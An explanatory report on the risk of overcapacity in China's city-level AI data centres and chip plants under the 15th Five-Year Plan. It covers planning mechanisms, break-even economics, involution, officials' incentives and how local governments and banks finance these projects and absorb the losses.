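# Overcapacity risks in China's local AI and chip hubs under the 15th Five-Year Plan

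## The March 2026 warning and the plan behind it

China's 15th Five-Year Plan is the national economic and social plan for 2026 to 2030. Much of it involves artificial intelligence, and cities across the country are building data centres, chip plants and AI industry zones to meet its goals. This building risks creating overcapacity, meaning capacity that, for longer than a normal downturn, cannot earn back its full cost at the prices buyers will pay.

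In March 2026, the month the legislature approved the plan, the Singapore broadcaster Channel NewsAsia (CNA) reported on the building drive in Wuhan and Chongqing, two large inland cities on the Yangtze with ambitions in AI and chips. Analysts warned that cities were building because they had targets to meet and access to finance, often without orders from customers, and that the new capacity could exceed paying demand. This had already happened in other Chinese industries.

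Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the research firm Trivium China, made a related complaint the same month in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments on the plan. Schaefer wrote that local governments had raced to build data centres to hit digitalisation targets, often with little regard for the local grid, the supply of renewable power or actual demand. President Xi Jinping had cautioned against excessive local investment in AI in July 2025, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning body, spoke out against disorderly competition in the sector the next month. Fortune (2025) reported that policymakers wanted to avoid a repeat of the overcapacity in electric vehicles.

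### What a local hub contains

A hub here is a city or zone where AI firms, data centres or chip plants cluster with government backing. These are very different businesses. A data centre is a building or campus of servers, with the power supply and cooling to run them continuously, and its owner sells processing time over a network. AI data centres use specialised processors to train and run models. Chinese statistics list their output as "intelligent computing", separate from the general computing behind websites and office software.

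A chip plant prints circuits onto silicon discs called wafers, and its products can be shipped anywhere in the world. Chip plants are also very expensive. The fourth-phase project of Nexchip, a chipmaker in Anhui province, cost 35.5 billion yuan, and the company expects to start production there in the last quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *반도체에서 컴퓨팅 파워까지...中, '지역별 맞춤형' AI 생태계 구축* (2026), a Korean-language survey of China's regional AI industries. An industry park, finally, is land, offices and shared facilities that a local government lays out for firms in related fields. A well-known example is Optics Valley in Wuhan, in a province whose firms work in optical communications, chips, displays and network equipment.

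Many places have only one of these, and they need not be big cities. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) described a nationwide scramble for data centres in which some major cities were losing new investment to towns and counties.

Chinese officials measure computing capacity in petaflops (P) or exaflops (EFLOPS). A petaflops is 10^15 floating-point operations per second, and an exaflops is 1,000 petaflops. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), citing the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), reported that China had 2,185 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity at the end of June 2026, 177 percent more than a year before. That growth rate implies roughly 790 EFLOPS in mid-2025.

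The computing centre at Lichuan, a small city in the mountains of Hubei province, is at the other end of the scale. By Xinhua's figures, it has about 150 petaflops (0.15 EFLOPS), roughly one fifteen-thousandth of the national total. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, is rated at about one petaflops in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI work, so a centre of Lichuan's size is equivalent to perhaps 150 H100s.

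All these figures give the maximum speed of the installed chips, so a data centre with no customers is rated at as many petaflops as a full one. A chip's rating is also much higher for calculations on short, imprecise numbers than on long ones, so totals from different sources are not always comparable.

### How a national goal reaches a city

The present plan is the fifteenth since China adopted the Soviet practice of five-year cycles in the 1950s, according to Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race* (2026). But Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, regards the modern plans as high-level guidance that can be carried out with a good deal of flexibility.

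The Communist Party's Central Committee first issues recommendations for the coming plan, which officials then turn into a full text called the outline. Kreab's *Weekly China Insight* (2026) reports that the NDRC led the drafting this time, spending about a year on internal research reports, expert meetings and pilot trials, and consulting ministries, local governments, and state-owned and private firms. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the outline on 12 March 2026 (Harris, *Plenums and Plans in China*, 2026), and the government published it the next day.

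EUCLERA, a technical-assistance project on Chinese legal reform, has translated the full text into English as *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. A table near the front lists 20 main indicators. Eight are binding and cover schooling, carbon emissions, air and water quality, forests, and the supply of grain and energy. The other twelve are "anticipatory", which means the government expects the result and tries to create the conditions for it. None of the 20 measures computing capacity, chip output or the use of AI. The nearest is an anticipatory indicator for the share of core digital industries in GDP, which planners expect to rise from 10.5 percent in 2024 to 12.5 percent in 2030.

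The government passes the two kinds of indicator down the hierarchy differently. Under the plan's last chapter, it divides up the binding indicators and assigns responsibility for them, but for industrial development goals it promises only a favourable policy and legal environment. No city therefore received a quota of petaflops from the national plan.

Cities do have to align their plans with the national one. Each province must submit its own five-year plan to the development and reform authorities of the State Council, China's cabinet, who check it against the national plan. The province then guides the plans of its cities and counties so that the locations of major industries and infrastructure fit national priorities. Ministries write plans for single sectors. Annual plans divide the five-year tasks into yearly ones, and all regions and departments report on their progress. Major engineering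 projects in the national plan get faster approval and priority for land and funding.

In practice the levels work almost in parallel. Provinces and major cities had picked AI, humanoid robots and other booming sectors as priorities for 2026 by December 2025 (CGTN, 2025), more than two months before the national plan was final. The finished provincial outlines closely follow the national one's vocabulary. The term "artificial intelligence" appears more than 1,400 times across the 31 outlines, according to People's Daily's *China’s 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026), or about 45 times per province. In a contribution to DigiChina, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions in the national plan, up from six in its 2021 predecessor.

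The broad national aim for chips becomes more specific in industry and provincial plans. The national plan's entry on integrated circuits mentions improving advanced manufacturing but gives no sizes or volumes. People's Daily's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the authorities released a plan for the electronics industry, with "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" as its first priority and targets for the industry's scale. The coastal province of Zhejiang was more specific still. Its draft industrial plan, on which Chen also reported, aims for rapid progress on chips at the 3- to 7-nanometre level. Smaller numbers refer to newer processes that pack circuits more densely.

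City-level documents can be even more specific about who does what. In its outline, Chongqing commits to upgrading a shared computing hub with neighbouring Chengdu and to carrying out the national AI programme jointly, according to Yang (2026), in *Chengdu-Chongqing Eyes AI Breakthrough as China Expands "AI Plus" Initiative*.

### The plan on computing and chips

Most of the material on AI is in the plan's "Digital China" section. The chapter on computing begins with a promise to build infrastructure in a coordinated, orderly way, which Schaefer reads as Beijing reasserting control over where capacity goes. The planners then commit to speeding up the national hub clusters, concentrations of large data centres in designated regions. Other regions may expand "moderately" where conditions suit, to serve users who need fast responses. The planners commit only to feasibility studies for the largest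 AI clusters.

The plan also includes a nationwide network to connect existing computing centers, with a platform to monitor capacity and schedule work, so that a job from one city could run on idle machines in another. To support demand, the chapter includes government purchases of computing services, leasing of computing power, and lower costs for small and medium-sized firms. EUCLERA's translation gives no funding or volume for any of these measures.

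The plan's semiconductor goals cover nearly the whole chip industry. Chinese policy distinguishes mature chips, made with older processes, usually 28 nanometres and above, from advanced chips, made with the newest processes available to manufacturers and including AI processors. The plan aims to refine mature chips and improve the manufacture of advanced ones. Its goals also cover high-performance processors, high-density memory, production equipment, materials, and special semiconductors such as those used in power electronics. A separate list of frontier technologies includes high-performance AI chips and the software to run them. The government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits and a few other fields.

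Triolo thinks the goal is less to meet any single performance or capacity target than to build a complete domestic system, from chips through software and data to applications, that could withstand foreign pressure. That pressure includes American export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati's commentary for the German think tank MERICS, cites a Bloomberg report of up to 500 billion yuan in additional subsidies for semiconductor companies.

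A different chapter names Wuhan and Chongqing, along with Chengdu and Xi'an, as sites for regional science and technology innovation centres. These rank one tier below the international centres that the government supports in Beijing, Shanghai and the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong and Guangdong.

### AI Plus and its adoption targets

AI Plus is the national programme to spread AI through industry, services and government. It first appeared in the government's annual work report for 2024, according to *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026), and remained little more than a slogan until the summer of 2025. The State Council, China's cabinet, then set out the details in *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), which was dated 21 August, made public on 26 August and addressed to every province and ministry. Its six fields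 are science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and international cooperation.

The document is the source of two percentages that recur in almost every account of Chinese AI policy. The "penetration rate" of new-generation intelligent terminals and AI agents should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). An intelligent terminal is a device with AI built in, such as a phone, computer or robot, and an agent is software that carries out tasks for its user. Press reports often shorten this. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026), for instance, describes the goal as integrating AI into 90 percent of the economy. The original targets cover how widely people and firms use certain products,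 and don't specify how much computing they will use or what they will pay for it.

The five-year plan made AI Plus a top priority but did not include the percentages among its indicators. It summarises the programme as a list of applications, from forecasting wind and solar output to AI-assisted teachers.

Arcesati reads the two figures as aspirations that signal to party officials and firms where the centre wants them to direct their efforts, while sectoral and provincial plans hold the detail. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) calls the targets concrete but describes much the same mechanism. The centre signals demand, local governments and private capital supply the rest, many projects fail, some succeed, and the economy grows. China used this approach for internet services in the 2010s. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in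 Washington, doubted that it would work again, mainly because venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups had dropped by nearly half in early 2025. That objection is somewhat weaker now. Triolo pointed out that by March 2026 several Chinese AI and chip firms had raised money on the stock market and large banks were expanding their lending to technology companies. Singer also argued that a hospital or factory needs months or years of development before AI works reliably in it, which does not depend on funding conditions.

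### East Data, West Computing

Most of China's computing users are in the east, while much of its spare land and cheap power is in the west. The national East Data, West Computing programme therefore places data centres in western provinces and links them to eastern customers by fast networks. The government launched it in 2022 with eight national computing hubs. Four serve the big population centres of Beijing and its surroundings, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, the Greater Bay Area, and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four are in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. In this programme, "hub" is an official designation, narrower than the general sense used above. It covers Chongqing but not Wuhan, regardless of how many data centres Wuhan builds.

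The division of labour depends on latency, the delay between a request and its answer. A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back, not counting delays in the equipment along the way. That can matter a great deal to a trading system or a car, but makes no difference to a company training a model for weeks. In principle, work that can tolerate the delay goes west and the rest stays near the cities.

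Western provinces want data centres partly because they have more wind and solar power than they can use, and a data centre built nearby is a large customer for it. China Money Network's *China’s Shift to Western AI Data Centers Signals Tech Boom* (2026) lists lower-cost power, a cooler climate and available land as the reasons developers go to the north and northwest. National hub status also brings investment and preferential access to digital infrastructure, in return for strict targets on clean power and on how fully operators use their facilities.

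Inner Mongolia is the largest example. Its capacity had reached 220,000 petaflops (220 EFLOPS), according to provincial figures cited by CGTN (2026) in March. AI companies including DeepSeek are building giant data centres in Ulanqab, a city in the region. CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026) reported potato farms making way for them in November, and questions about water in the drought-prone area. In Guizhou, in the southwest, Huawei has put its servers in a mock-European town. Residents there have seen better jobs and infrastructure, though researchers in The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026) thought the wider economic benefit was limited.

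More building is likely, since the NDRC and other agencies are drafting plans for a national network of computing hubs that would cost around 2 trillion yuan over five years, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Standard. The western centres will not fully replace those in the cities, which have better connections and are closer to users. Chongqing intends to use both. The head of China Mobile's Chongqing company said it would coordinate its own data centres with computing power from Xinjiang, in China's far northwest, iChongqing reported.

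## What counts as overcapacity

The word "overcapacity" has three common meanings in analysts' warnings about China, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same plant.

### Three meanings of the word

Engineers measure a plant's utilisation rate, which is its output as a share of the most it could produce. A low rate suggests the plant is too big. Steel mills worldwide ran at 76 percent of capacity in 2025, according to the OECD's *Global steelmaking capacity reaches new highs*, well below the level the industry can sustain.

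No single utilization rate is healthy for every industry, though. Baden-Fuller (1990), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on how Western firms dealt with excess capacity, points out that some plants make money without ever reaching the full capacity that engineers calculate for them. In *Initiation of Section 301 Investigations* (2026), the Office of the United States Trade Representative regards about 80 percent as healthy for many sectors. China's rate in 2025 was lower, at 74.4 percent. But the same document gives an estimate of only about 75 percent for manufacturing worldwide, and a peak of 79.9 percent for the United States in the past fifteen years, so the 80 percent benchmark is not much help in judging China.

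In trade disputes, overcapacity usually means output above what the home market will buy, so exports are treated as a symptom. USTR opened investigations into 16 economies in March 2026, and it accepts large trade surpluses as evidence of excess capacity, alongside idle plant and unprofitable firms. One of the 16 is Norway, whose surplus comes largely from mineral fuels. By this reasoning, a busy, profitable oil field adds to a country's overcapacity. This definition hardly applies to a data centre with Chinese customers, and it would treat any chip plant that exports most of its output as a sign of overcapacity, however well the plant did.

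The remaining approach is based on costs. The commodities consultancy CRU suggests that a steel mill's over-capacity might be the volume it sells below full cost under steady conditions. Baden-Fuller similarly describes excess capacity as a state in which demand is too weak for firms' revenue to cover their financial obligations.

In this report, overcapacity means capacity that does not earn enough from customers to cover its costs. This definition follows the March 2026 warning that cities and their lenders would pay for buildings and machines, and that customers would not pay enough to cover the cost. It works for both data centres and chip plants, and it needs no benchmark for a healthy utilisation rate. However, owners seldom publish their costs or the prices they actually charge. Utilisation rates are much easier to find, but they are only useful once we know what rate a given plant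 needs to cover its costs.

### The break-even rate

A simple formula gives that rate:

u* = F / ((p − v) × K)

Here u* is the share of its available hours that a data centre must sell to break even over a year. F is the yearly fixed cost, mainly depreciation, interest, rent and staff. K is the number of hours available in the year, p is the price per hour, and v is the running cost per hour, mostly electricity. Each hour sold contributes p − v towards the fixed cost, so the formula divides F by the contribution from selling all K hours.

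A hypothetical cluster of 1,000 AI processors, or accelerators, offers 8.76 million accelerator-hours a year. In this example, F is 40 million yuan and v is 2 yuan.

| Price per hour (yuan) | Break-even utilisation | Yearly result if full (million yuan) | Yearly result at 80 percent (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | +30.1 | +16.1 |
| 7 | 91% | +3.8 | −5.0 |
| 6 | 114% | −5.0 | −12.0 |
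| 3 | 457% | −31.2 | −33.0 |

A break-even rate above 100 percent means that the owner cannot break even. In this example that happens when the price falls below about 6.57 yuan an hour, the full cost of an accelerator-hour when every accelerator is busy all year. A full data centre can therefore lose money, while one that is 60 percent full can make a small profit if customers pay 10 yuan. An engineer would see the second data centre as the one with the problem, because 40 percent of its capacity is idle.

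Subsidies can make a loss-making cluster profitable for its owner. If a city pays half the fixed cost, an owner charging 6 yuan breaks even at 57 percent instead of 114 percent, and at 70 percent would report a profit of about 4.5 million yuan. The cluster still costs the same, but the city pays 20 million yuan of that each year. The argument about overcapacity therefore concerns viable demand, meaning demand from buyers who will pay a price that covers full cost without continuing subsidy. A profit in the owner's accounts is weak evidence of viable demand unless we also know how much the government contributed.

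### Why a glut lasts

Owners usually have good reason to keep a loss-making data centre open. At 6 yuan an hour, the full cluster loses 5 million yuan a year. If it closed, the owner would save on electricity but still owe the 40 million. Even at 3 yuan, the owner loses almost 9 million yuan a year less by running it than by closing it. Once the owner has spent the money on buildings and chips, any price above the running cost of 2 yuan is worth accepting.

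The price can therefore fall from 6.57 yuan to 2 without any capacity leaving the market. Real owners would close at somewhat above 2 yuan, because closing also saves some of their fixed costs, such as part of the payroll. But Chinese firms have sometimes kept selling below even their running costs. *What's New about Involution?* (Pettis, 2025) reports that many solar panel makers did so in late 2024 and early 2025, under pressure to clear their inventories. A data centre has no inventory to clear, because unsold hours can't be stored.

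Even owners who expect prices to stay low may wait for someone else to close first. Baden-Fuller illustrates this with two firms, A and B. If both stay in the market, A loses 1.5 and B loses 1.0. Leaving costs nothing, and the firm that remains makes a profit of 3.0 if it is A or 2.0 if it is B. Each firm would do better by leaving than by staying alongside its rival, but would gain most if the rival left, so both may stay for a long time. The firm that would earn more alone does not always outlast the other. A would earn more alone, but B loses less while both stay, so B can credibly threaten never to leave.

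Closing also costs money. The owner may have to dismantle equipment, clean up the site and pay off workers, and specialised machinery often has little resale value. Governments can also discourage closure, because a government that lets a plant close has to deal with the unemployment while plants elsewhere get the customers. Baden-Fuller's examples are Western countries and American states, but Chinese cities have similar incentives. Those incentives are probably weaker for data centres than for chip plants, because a data centre employs few people once it is running.

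A steel furnace can last for decades, whereas an AI accelerator loses much of its value in around five years as faster ones appear, and its owner can sell it to another data centre in the meantime. A glut of accelerators should therefore clear sooner than a glut of steelworks, provided cities stop adding more, although the buildings, power connections and debt will last longer.

### Conditions that resemble overcapacity

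An industry in a slump also has idle plant and losses. In a cyclical industry this is normal, and high profits at the peak make up for the bad years. But a slump and lasting overcapacity look the same at first. Baden-Fuller describes how Western managers in the 1970s mistook a long decline for a pause in growth and kept building. Some even sped up their plans after the first price wars, hoping to get ahead of competitors. Large-scale renting of AI accelerators is only a few years old, so it has no past cycle to compare with the present one.

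Firms also build spare capacity on purpose. Power companies keep plants for peak hours, and investment often comes in large units that take time to fill. A new data centre that is half empty in its first year may just need more time to attract customers. But building early is much riskier with AI chips than with roads or power lines, because the chips have a shorter useful life. If the invented cluster lasted five years and stood idle for the first two, it would have to run at 95 percent of capacity for the other three to break even at 10 yuan an hour, compared with 57 percent if it ran for all five.

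Duplication, where several cities build the same thing, is not necessarily overcapacity. If the country needs ten data centres, ten cities can build one each. Overcapacity becomes a risk when all ten cities plan to serve the same customers. The IMF's *People’s Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), the fund's regular review of the economy, says that competition between local governments has driven much of China's innovation and growth, but that local industrial policy has also led to overinvestment and duplication.

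Another form of overcapacity is mismatch, in which capacity of one type, in one place or at one time of day sits idle while there is a shortage of another. European carmakers were an early case. In the industries that Baden-Fuller surveyed, some firms were profitable and had almost no spare capacity, while others lost money and had a lot, because customers now wanted more variety than older factories could supply. The managers of those factories often blamed weak demand. In computing, Kong and Li expect the planned national network to reduce mismatch between regions and raise utilisation.

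Mismatch becomes overcapacity when fixing it costs more than the idle machines could then earn. A data centre in the wrong province may need only a better network connection. One with the wrong chips may need to replace most of its equipment, and a shortage of good chips elsewhere will not make its existing ones useful. Baden-Fuller would exclude plant that new technology has made obsolete. That exclusion seems too broad for AI hubs, because chips become obsolete so quickly that buying too many, or the wrong ones, is a large part of the risk.

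### Involution

Chinese officials now discuss much of this as involution, or *neijuan*, their term for price competition so intense that most firms in an industry lose money. *Punching Down* (Thornton, 2025) traces the word's history through anthropology. Clifford Geertz popularised it in work on Indonesian rice farming, where extra labour raised the harvest per field but not per worker. Chinese internet users took it up around 2018 to complain about exhausting competition for small advantages, and in July 2024 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, applied it to business. *Turning competition from cutthroat to constructive* (Zhou, 2026) notes that by March 2026 the term had appeared in the premier's annual report two years running, officially translated as "rat-race competition".

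The IMF defines involution as "excessive" price competition but doesn't specify what counts as excessive. Bai Chong'en, an economist at Tsinghua University, gives a more precise definition in *“内卷式”竞争怎么看、怎么治*, an interview with the Communist Party's main journal, Qiushi. He says involution occurs when rivals in an industry without a monopoly cut prices until most of them lose profit and many make losses. Unlike ordinary competition, which drives out a few weak firms, involution harms most of the industry.

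The invented cluster shows how this can happen. Suppose several owners each have such a cluster, 60 percent full at 7 yuan an hour, and each loses 13.7 million yuan a year. One owner cuts the price to 6 yuan, fills up with customers from the others, and reduces its loss to 5 million. The others have to match the price to get their customers back. Each owner has acted sensibly, but they are all 60 percent full again, at 6 yuan, and each loses 19 million a year.

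Bai gives three conditions for a price war: the products must be similar, customers must be able to switch cheaply, and capacity must be well above demand, since a firm with nothing left to sell gains little from cutting its price. Computing meets the first two only in part. One hour on a given accelerator is much like another, but Chinese data centres use several makes of chip, and Kong and Li note that the variety of hardware and software interfaces makes it costly to move work between them. That should soften price wars between data centres with different chips, but it also makes idle machines harder to fill.

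Involution and overcapacity can also occur separately. A remote city with one empty data centre and no local competitors has overcapacity without a price war. In a young industry, firms may sell at a loss for a while to win market share, and Bai thinks governments should be slow to interfere because this normally leaves fewer, stronger firms. *Main Characteristics, Formation Mechanisms, and Solutions for China's “Involutionary” Competition* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) lists overcapacity as a feature of involution, along with imitation and thin profits. Under that definition, it is hard to ask whether involution causes overcapacity or the reverse.

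Thornton argues that the campaign against involution shifts blame from the central leadership to local governments and firms. Pettis considers involution a new name for an old problem, an economy that increases production faster than its own demand, and expects that cutting capacity in one industry will push the excess into another. If Pettis is right, AI is a likely destination, because Beijing favours the industry and has not finished building it.

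### The warning as an argument

The March 2026 warning can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Cities build AI and chip capacity because they have targets and finance, and not because customers have placed orders.
2. They build much the same things.
3. Viable demand will grow more slowly than this capacity.
4. Surplus capacity will be slow to close or find another use.

Conclusion: China's AI and chip hubs will have lasting overcapacity.

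The argument depends mostly on the third and fourth premises. If viable demand falls well behind capacity and the surplus has no other outlet, there will be overcapacity whatever the cities' motives were. But if demand grows fast enough, building without orders will look like good planning. The first two premises explain why nobody would stop building in time.

**Targets and finance.** Pettis makes a strong case that after the property market fell in 2021–22, investment moved into factories across Chinese manufacturing because Beijing needed total investment to keep growing, not because anyone expected demand to speed up. Ling Chen's *China's Economic Involution* similarly blames central growth targets, along with pressure to reduce debt, for pushing local governments into favoured industries. Neither account shows that a particular data centre lacked customers. Contracts signed before construction,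 especially long ones with private firms, would be evidence that a data centre was built to meet expected demand, as would lenders' willingness to accept the risk without a government guarantee. A lease to another public body would be weaker evidence, because that body might also be following a target.

**Similar projects.** Local governments often choose similar industrial priorities without enough coordination, according to EAI (2025), a commentary from the East Asian Institute in Singapore. Kwan, in *"Involutional Competition" Leading to Oversupply in China*, describes overlapping investment as local authorities rush into new industries. The framework for the 15th Five-Year Plan advised provinces to avoid repetition, according to Yu (2025) in *China's Five-Year Plan bets on a risky new direction*. But two cities that both call themselves AI hubs may make different products. Lists of what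 each city sells, and to whom, would be better evidence of overlap than the wording of their plans. If the lists had little in common, the projects would not count as similar. Distance also matters, because data centres for fast local services compete mainly with others nearby, while chip plants compete with plants everywhere.

**Demand.** The premise about demand is the most uncertain because it is a forecast. Past failures are a reason for caution, but we can't use them to predict how much computing AI will need in 2030. The OECD, for example, attributes the steel glut of the 1970s partly to long-term demand forecasts that were much too optimistic. Prices that stay above full cost as capacity grows and subsidies shrink would be evidence against the premise. They would have to be prices for the same kind of capacity that cities are building, because a shortage of the best chips can raise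 their price while weaker ones sit idle. Rising use would not refute the premise, since use also rises when owners sell below cost.

There is good general evidence that **excess capacity is slow to close**. Kwan argues that weak bankruptcy procedures and the expectation of government bailouts keep inefficient firms going. A July 2025 essay in *Qiushi* also blamed bankruptcy rules and local interference for delaying closures, according to Trivium China's *Qiushi article on involution and overcapacity hints at policy response* (2025). Chinese officials told the IMF in late 2025 that their campaign was already raising prices and utilisation in the industries it targeted, but in October 2026 MERICS's *China Overcapacities Monitor* still put utilisation across industry as a whole below its pre-pandemic level. Most of this evidence comes from manufacturing, so it supports the premise more strongly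 for chip plants than for data centres. If owners closed, sold or refitted idle data centres within a year or two, and lenders accepted the losses, that would be good evidence against the premise.

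## Why cities build ahead of demand and who carries the losses

A city leader who approves a data centre gets credit for it as soon as construction starts. It takes several years to find out whether customers will pay for it. By then the leader has often moved to another post, and someone else has to deal with the result, usually with public money.

### What officials gain by building

*Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) describes how the Communist Party's Organization Department manages appointments and promotions at every level of government, from provinces down to townships. Superiors assess city leaders partly on investment, industrial upgrading and fiscal revenue, according to *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a brief from SCCEI, Stanford University's research centre on the Chinese economy. A leader's closest competitors for promotion are the heads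 of other cities in the same province. A large data centre adds its whole cost to a city's investment figures within a year or two, whether or not anyone has agreed to rent it.

National priorities also matter, and more than they used to. Until 2013, officials who introduced new local policies had about an 8 percent better chance of promotion, according to Stanford SCCEI's *The Consequences of Policy Centralization in China*, which summarises work by Luo and colleagues. After 2013 that advantage disappeared, and officials gained a similar one by carrying out central policies quickly and completely. AI projects suit an ambitious official under either system, because they raise investment and carry out a national programme. The data stop in 2020, so they describe officials' incentives just before the AI boom and don't show how any official decided on a particular data centre.

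Beijing has also told cities not to build blindly, but it is hard for officials to impress their superiors by deciding not to build a data centre, even when that is the sensible choice.

Leadership changes make long-term planning harder. Fang, Li and Lu (2025), in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, used language models to identify the target industries and policy tools in about 770,000 industrial policy documents from 2000 to 2022. They found that in the year a new leader arrives, a city's choice of industries moves closer to that of higher levels of government and further from its own earlier choices. Leaders who come from another city also tend to promote the industries that city favoured. A data centre that needs five years to pay for itself may therefore still be operating after the policy behind it has ended.

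### Why the tax system favours production

China's largest tax is value-added tax (VAT). The central government takes half of the revenue, and most of the rest goes to local governments where the producer is registered. A firm owes VAT on the difference between its sales and its purchases from other firms, and it can't deduct wages or interest. A factory can therefore lose money and still pay tax. An unprofitable factory is often better for the city than no factory, as long as shareholders or lenders keep it open.

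*Decentralized Industrial Policy*, by Chen, Liu and Song, finds a related conflict in trade between provinces. It uses data on what each province's industries buy from one another to estimate who gains from supporting which industry. The country as a whole may benefit most from supporting upstream industries, which supply many others, but a single province gains from "import substitution", or making what it used to buy from elsewhere in China. Each province therefore has reason to duplicate industries that exist in other provinces, even though this is poor policy for the country.

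This reasoning applies better to factories than to data centres. Firms can deduct the VAT on new equipment from the VAT they owe, so an operator that has just bought thousands of servers may pay very little for years. The operator also employs few people. A city that wants tax revenue would do better to attract the firms that make the servers.

### How a city pays for a hub

Dongguan, a large manufacturing city in the southern province of Guangdong, is trying to do that. In July 2026, it announced a project in the small coastal town of Shatian, which Chen reported as a 100 billion yuan data and computing park on a barren island. But under the city government's plan for its AI server industry, the site would be mainly for factories, with about 5,000 mu (roughly 820 acres) on Nizhou Island going to manufacturers of AI servers and their main components.

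The 100 billion yuan is a target for total investment on the island by 2030, not a sum the city has promised to spend, and the plan lists no firms that have agreed to build there. The city also wants output on the island to exceed 200 billion yuan. If this goes wrong, the result will be too many server factories, which sell to customers everywhere, rather than an idle data centre in a remote area.

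The plan shows that a city can pay for a hub in many ways, the simplest of which is land. City governments control the supply of building land, so they can discount it without spending cash. Dongguan will let the minimum land price for AI server projects fall to 70 percent of the local benchmark. It will also provide custom-built factories with the power supply, cooling pipes and waste treatment that manufacturers need. Fang and colleagues found that poorer regions rely more on cheap land because they can't afford the more expensive tools.

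**Guidance funds** are government investment funds that take stakes in firms to steer or attract an industry. Dongguan plans a 20 billion yuan group of these funds to invest in firms inside and outside the city and encourage them to set up factories, regional headquarters or research centres in Dongguan. Smaller cities have their own funds. Jiujiang, a river port in Jiangxi province, has a 2 billion yuan fund and has already invested 1.085 billion yuan of it, mainly in power and computing infrastructure, according to Zhang and Xu (2026). Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has set up a 3 billion yuan fund for computing, AI and data, as Lian (2026) reported, and will spend another 128 million yuan a year on support such as computing vouchers.

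Dongguan also promises that fund managers who have done their duty will not be liable for losses, and that the city will tolerate more risk. This makes sense, because managers punished for every failed investment would buy only safe assets, and the fund would be useless for backing new industries. But fund managers are also among the few people in a position to question an optimistic forecast, and the exemption gives them less to fear from getting it wrong.

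Cities often build through **local government financing vehicles**, which are companies they own that borrow and build on their behalf. The city transfers land or other assets to the company, which uses them to borrow from banks and bond investors. The company then builds an industrial park or a data hall and leases it to an operator, whose rent is meant to repay the debt. Lenders usually assume that the city will not let its company default, so the loan can look safe even when the project is risky, and they have less reason to check whether the building will find tenants.

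Policy also affects lending to private firms. Fang and colleagues found that firms in industries with supportive policies received about 6 percent more in subsidies and were 2.3 percentage points more likely to have long-term debt. These are averages across all industries, and the effects on existing firms were smaller.

**Electricity subsidies** lower a data centre's running costs. In November 2025, Trivium China's *How China's AI infrastructure push supports its drive for tech self-sufficiency* described a Financial Times report that new subsidies were cutting energy bills by up to half for some of the country's largest data centres. Technology companies had complained that Chinese AI chips, such as Huawei's, used more power than Nvidia's for the same work. Around the same time, Reuters reported that the authorities had told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic chips.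 The subsidies therefore partly compensate operators for the cost of the government's domestic-chip policy.

Subsidies help good data centres survive, but they also make it easier for a surplus to last, because bad data centres can cut prices further before they close. The hypothetical cluster of 1,000 accelerators costs 2 yuan per accelerator-hour to run. If all of that were electricity and the city paid half, the cluster would break even at 76 percent utilisation instead of 91 percent when customers pay 7 yuan an hour. But it would also be worth running at any price above 1 yuan, whereas without the subsidy the owner would shut it down once the price fell below 2 yuan.

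Some of the money is private. According to Nantong Municipal Government (2026), the state-owned carrier China Telecom and the New York-listed data centre company VNET are each planning a computing cluster in Rudong, a coastal county in Jiangsu province, and VNET's would have at least 200 megawatts of computing equipment. Running continuously, that equipment would use about 1.75 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 12 percent of what the county's wind and solar farms generate. A commercial company that puts its own capital into a project probably expects customers.

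*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that the largest commercial tenant leases about a fifth of the country's data centre capacity, but Trivium China writes that the vast majority of data centres take at least some state funds. The premise that cities build without orders is therefore too strong for the industry as a whole. It fits best where a public company builds, a public fund invests and no tenant has signed.

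### Who carries the losses

When customers fail to arrive, the loss passes through several organisations before anyone has to acknowledge it.

| Party | Gain when building starts | Loss if customers do not come |
|---|---|---|
| City leader | Credit for investment and for following national policy | Usually little, especially after a change of post |
| City government | Investment, construction jobs, hope of later tax | Cheap land, subsidies and the cost of supporting its companies |
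| Financing vehicle | New assets and new loans | The rent it needs to repay its debt |
| Guidance fund | A stake in a promising firm | Part or all of the stake |
| Bank, usually state-owned | A loan with apparent city backing | Late repayment, lower interest or a write-off |
| Private operator | Cheap land, buildings and power | Its own capital |

The private operator has a stake in the project, which limits how reckless it will be, but that stake shrinks as the city contributes more. Officials can be held responsible under central rules for unlawful borrowing even after they leave a post, but making a bad forecast is usually not illegal.

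Banks can also postpone a loss for many years. At the end of 2022, a state-owned road builder in Zunyi, a city in Guizhou, announced that its banks had agreed to spread 15.6 billion yuan of loans over twenty years, with no principal due for the first ten. This avoided a default, but the banks could not lend that money for more useful projects while it remained with a company that could not repay on time.

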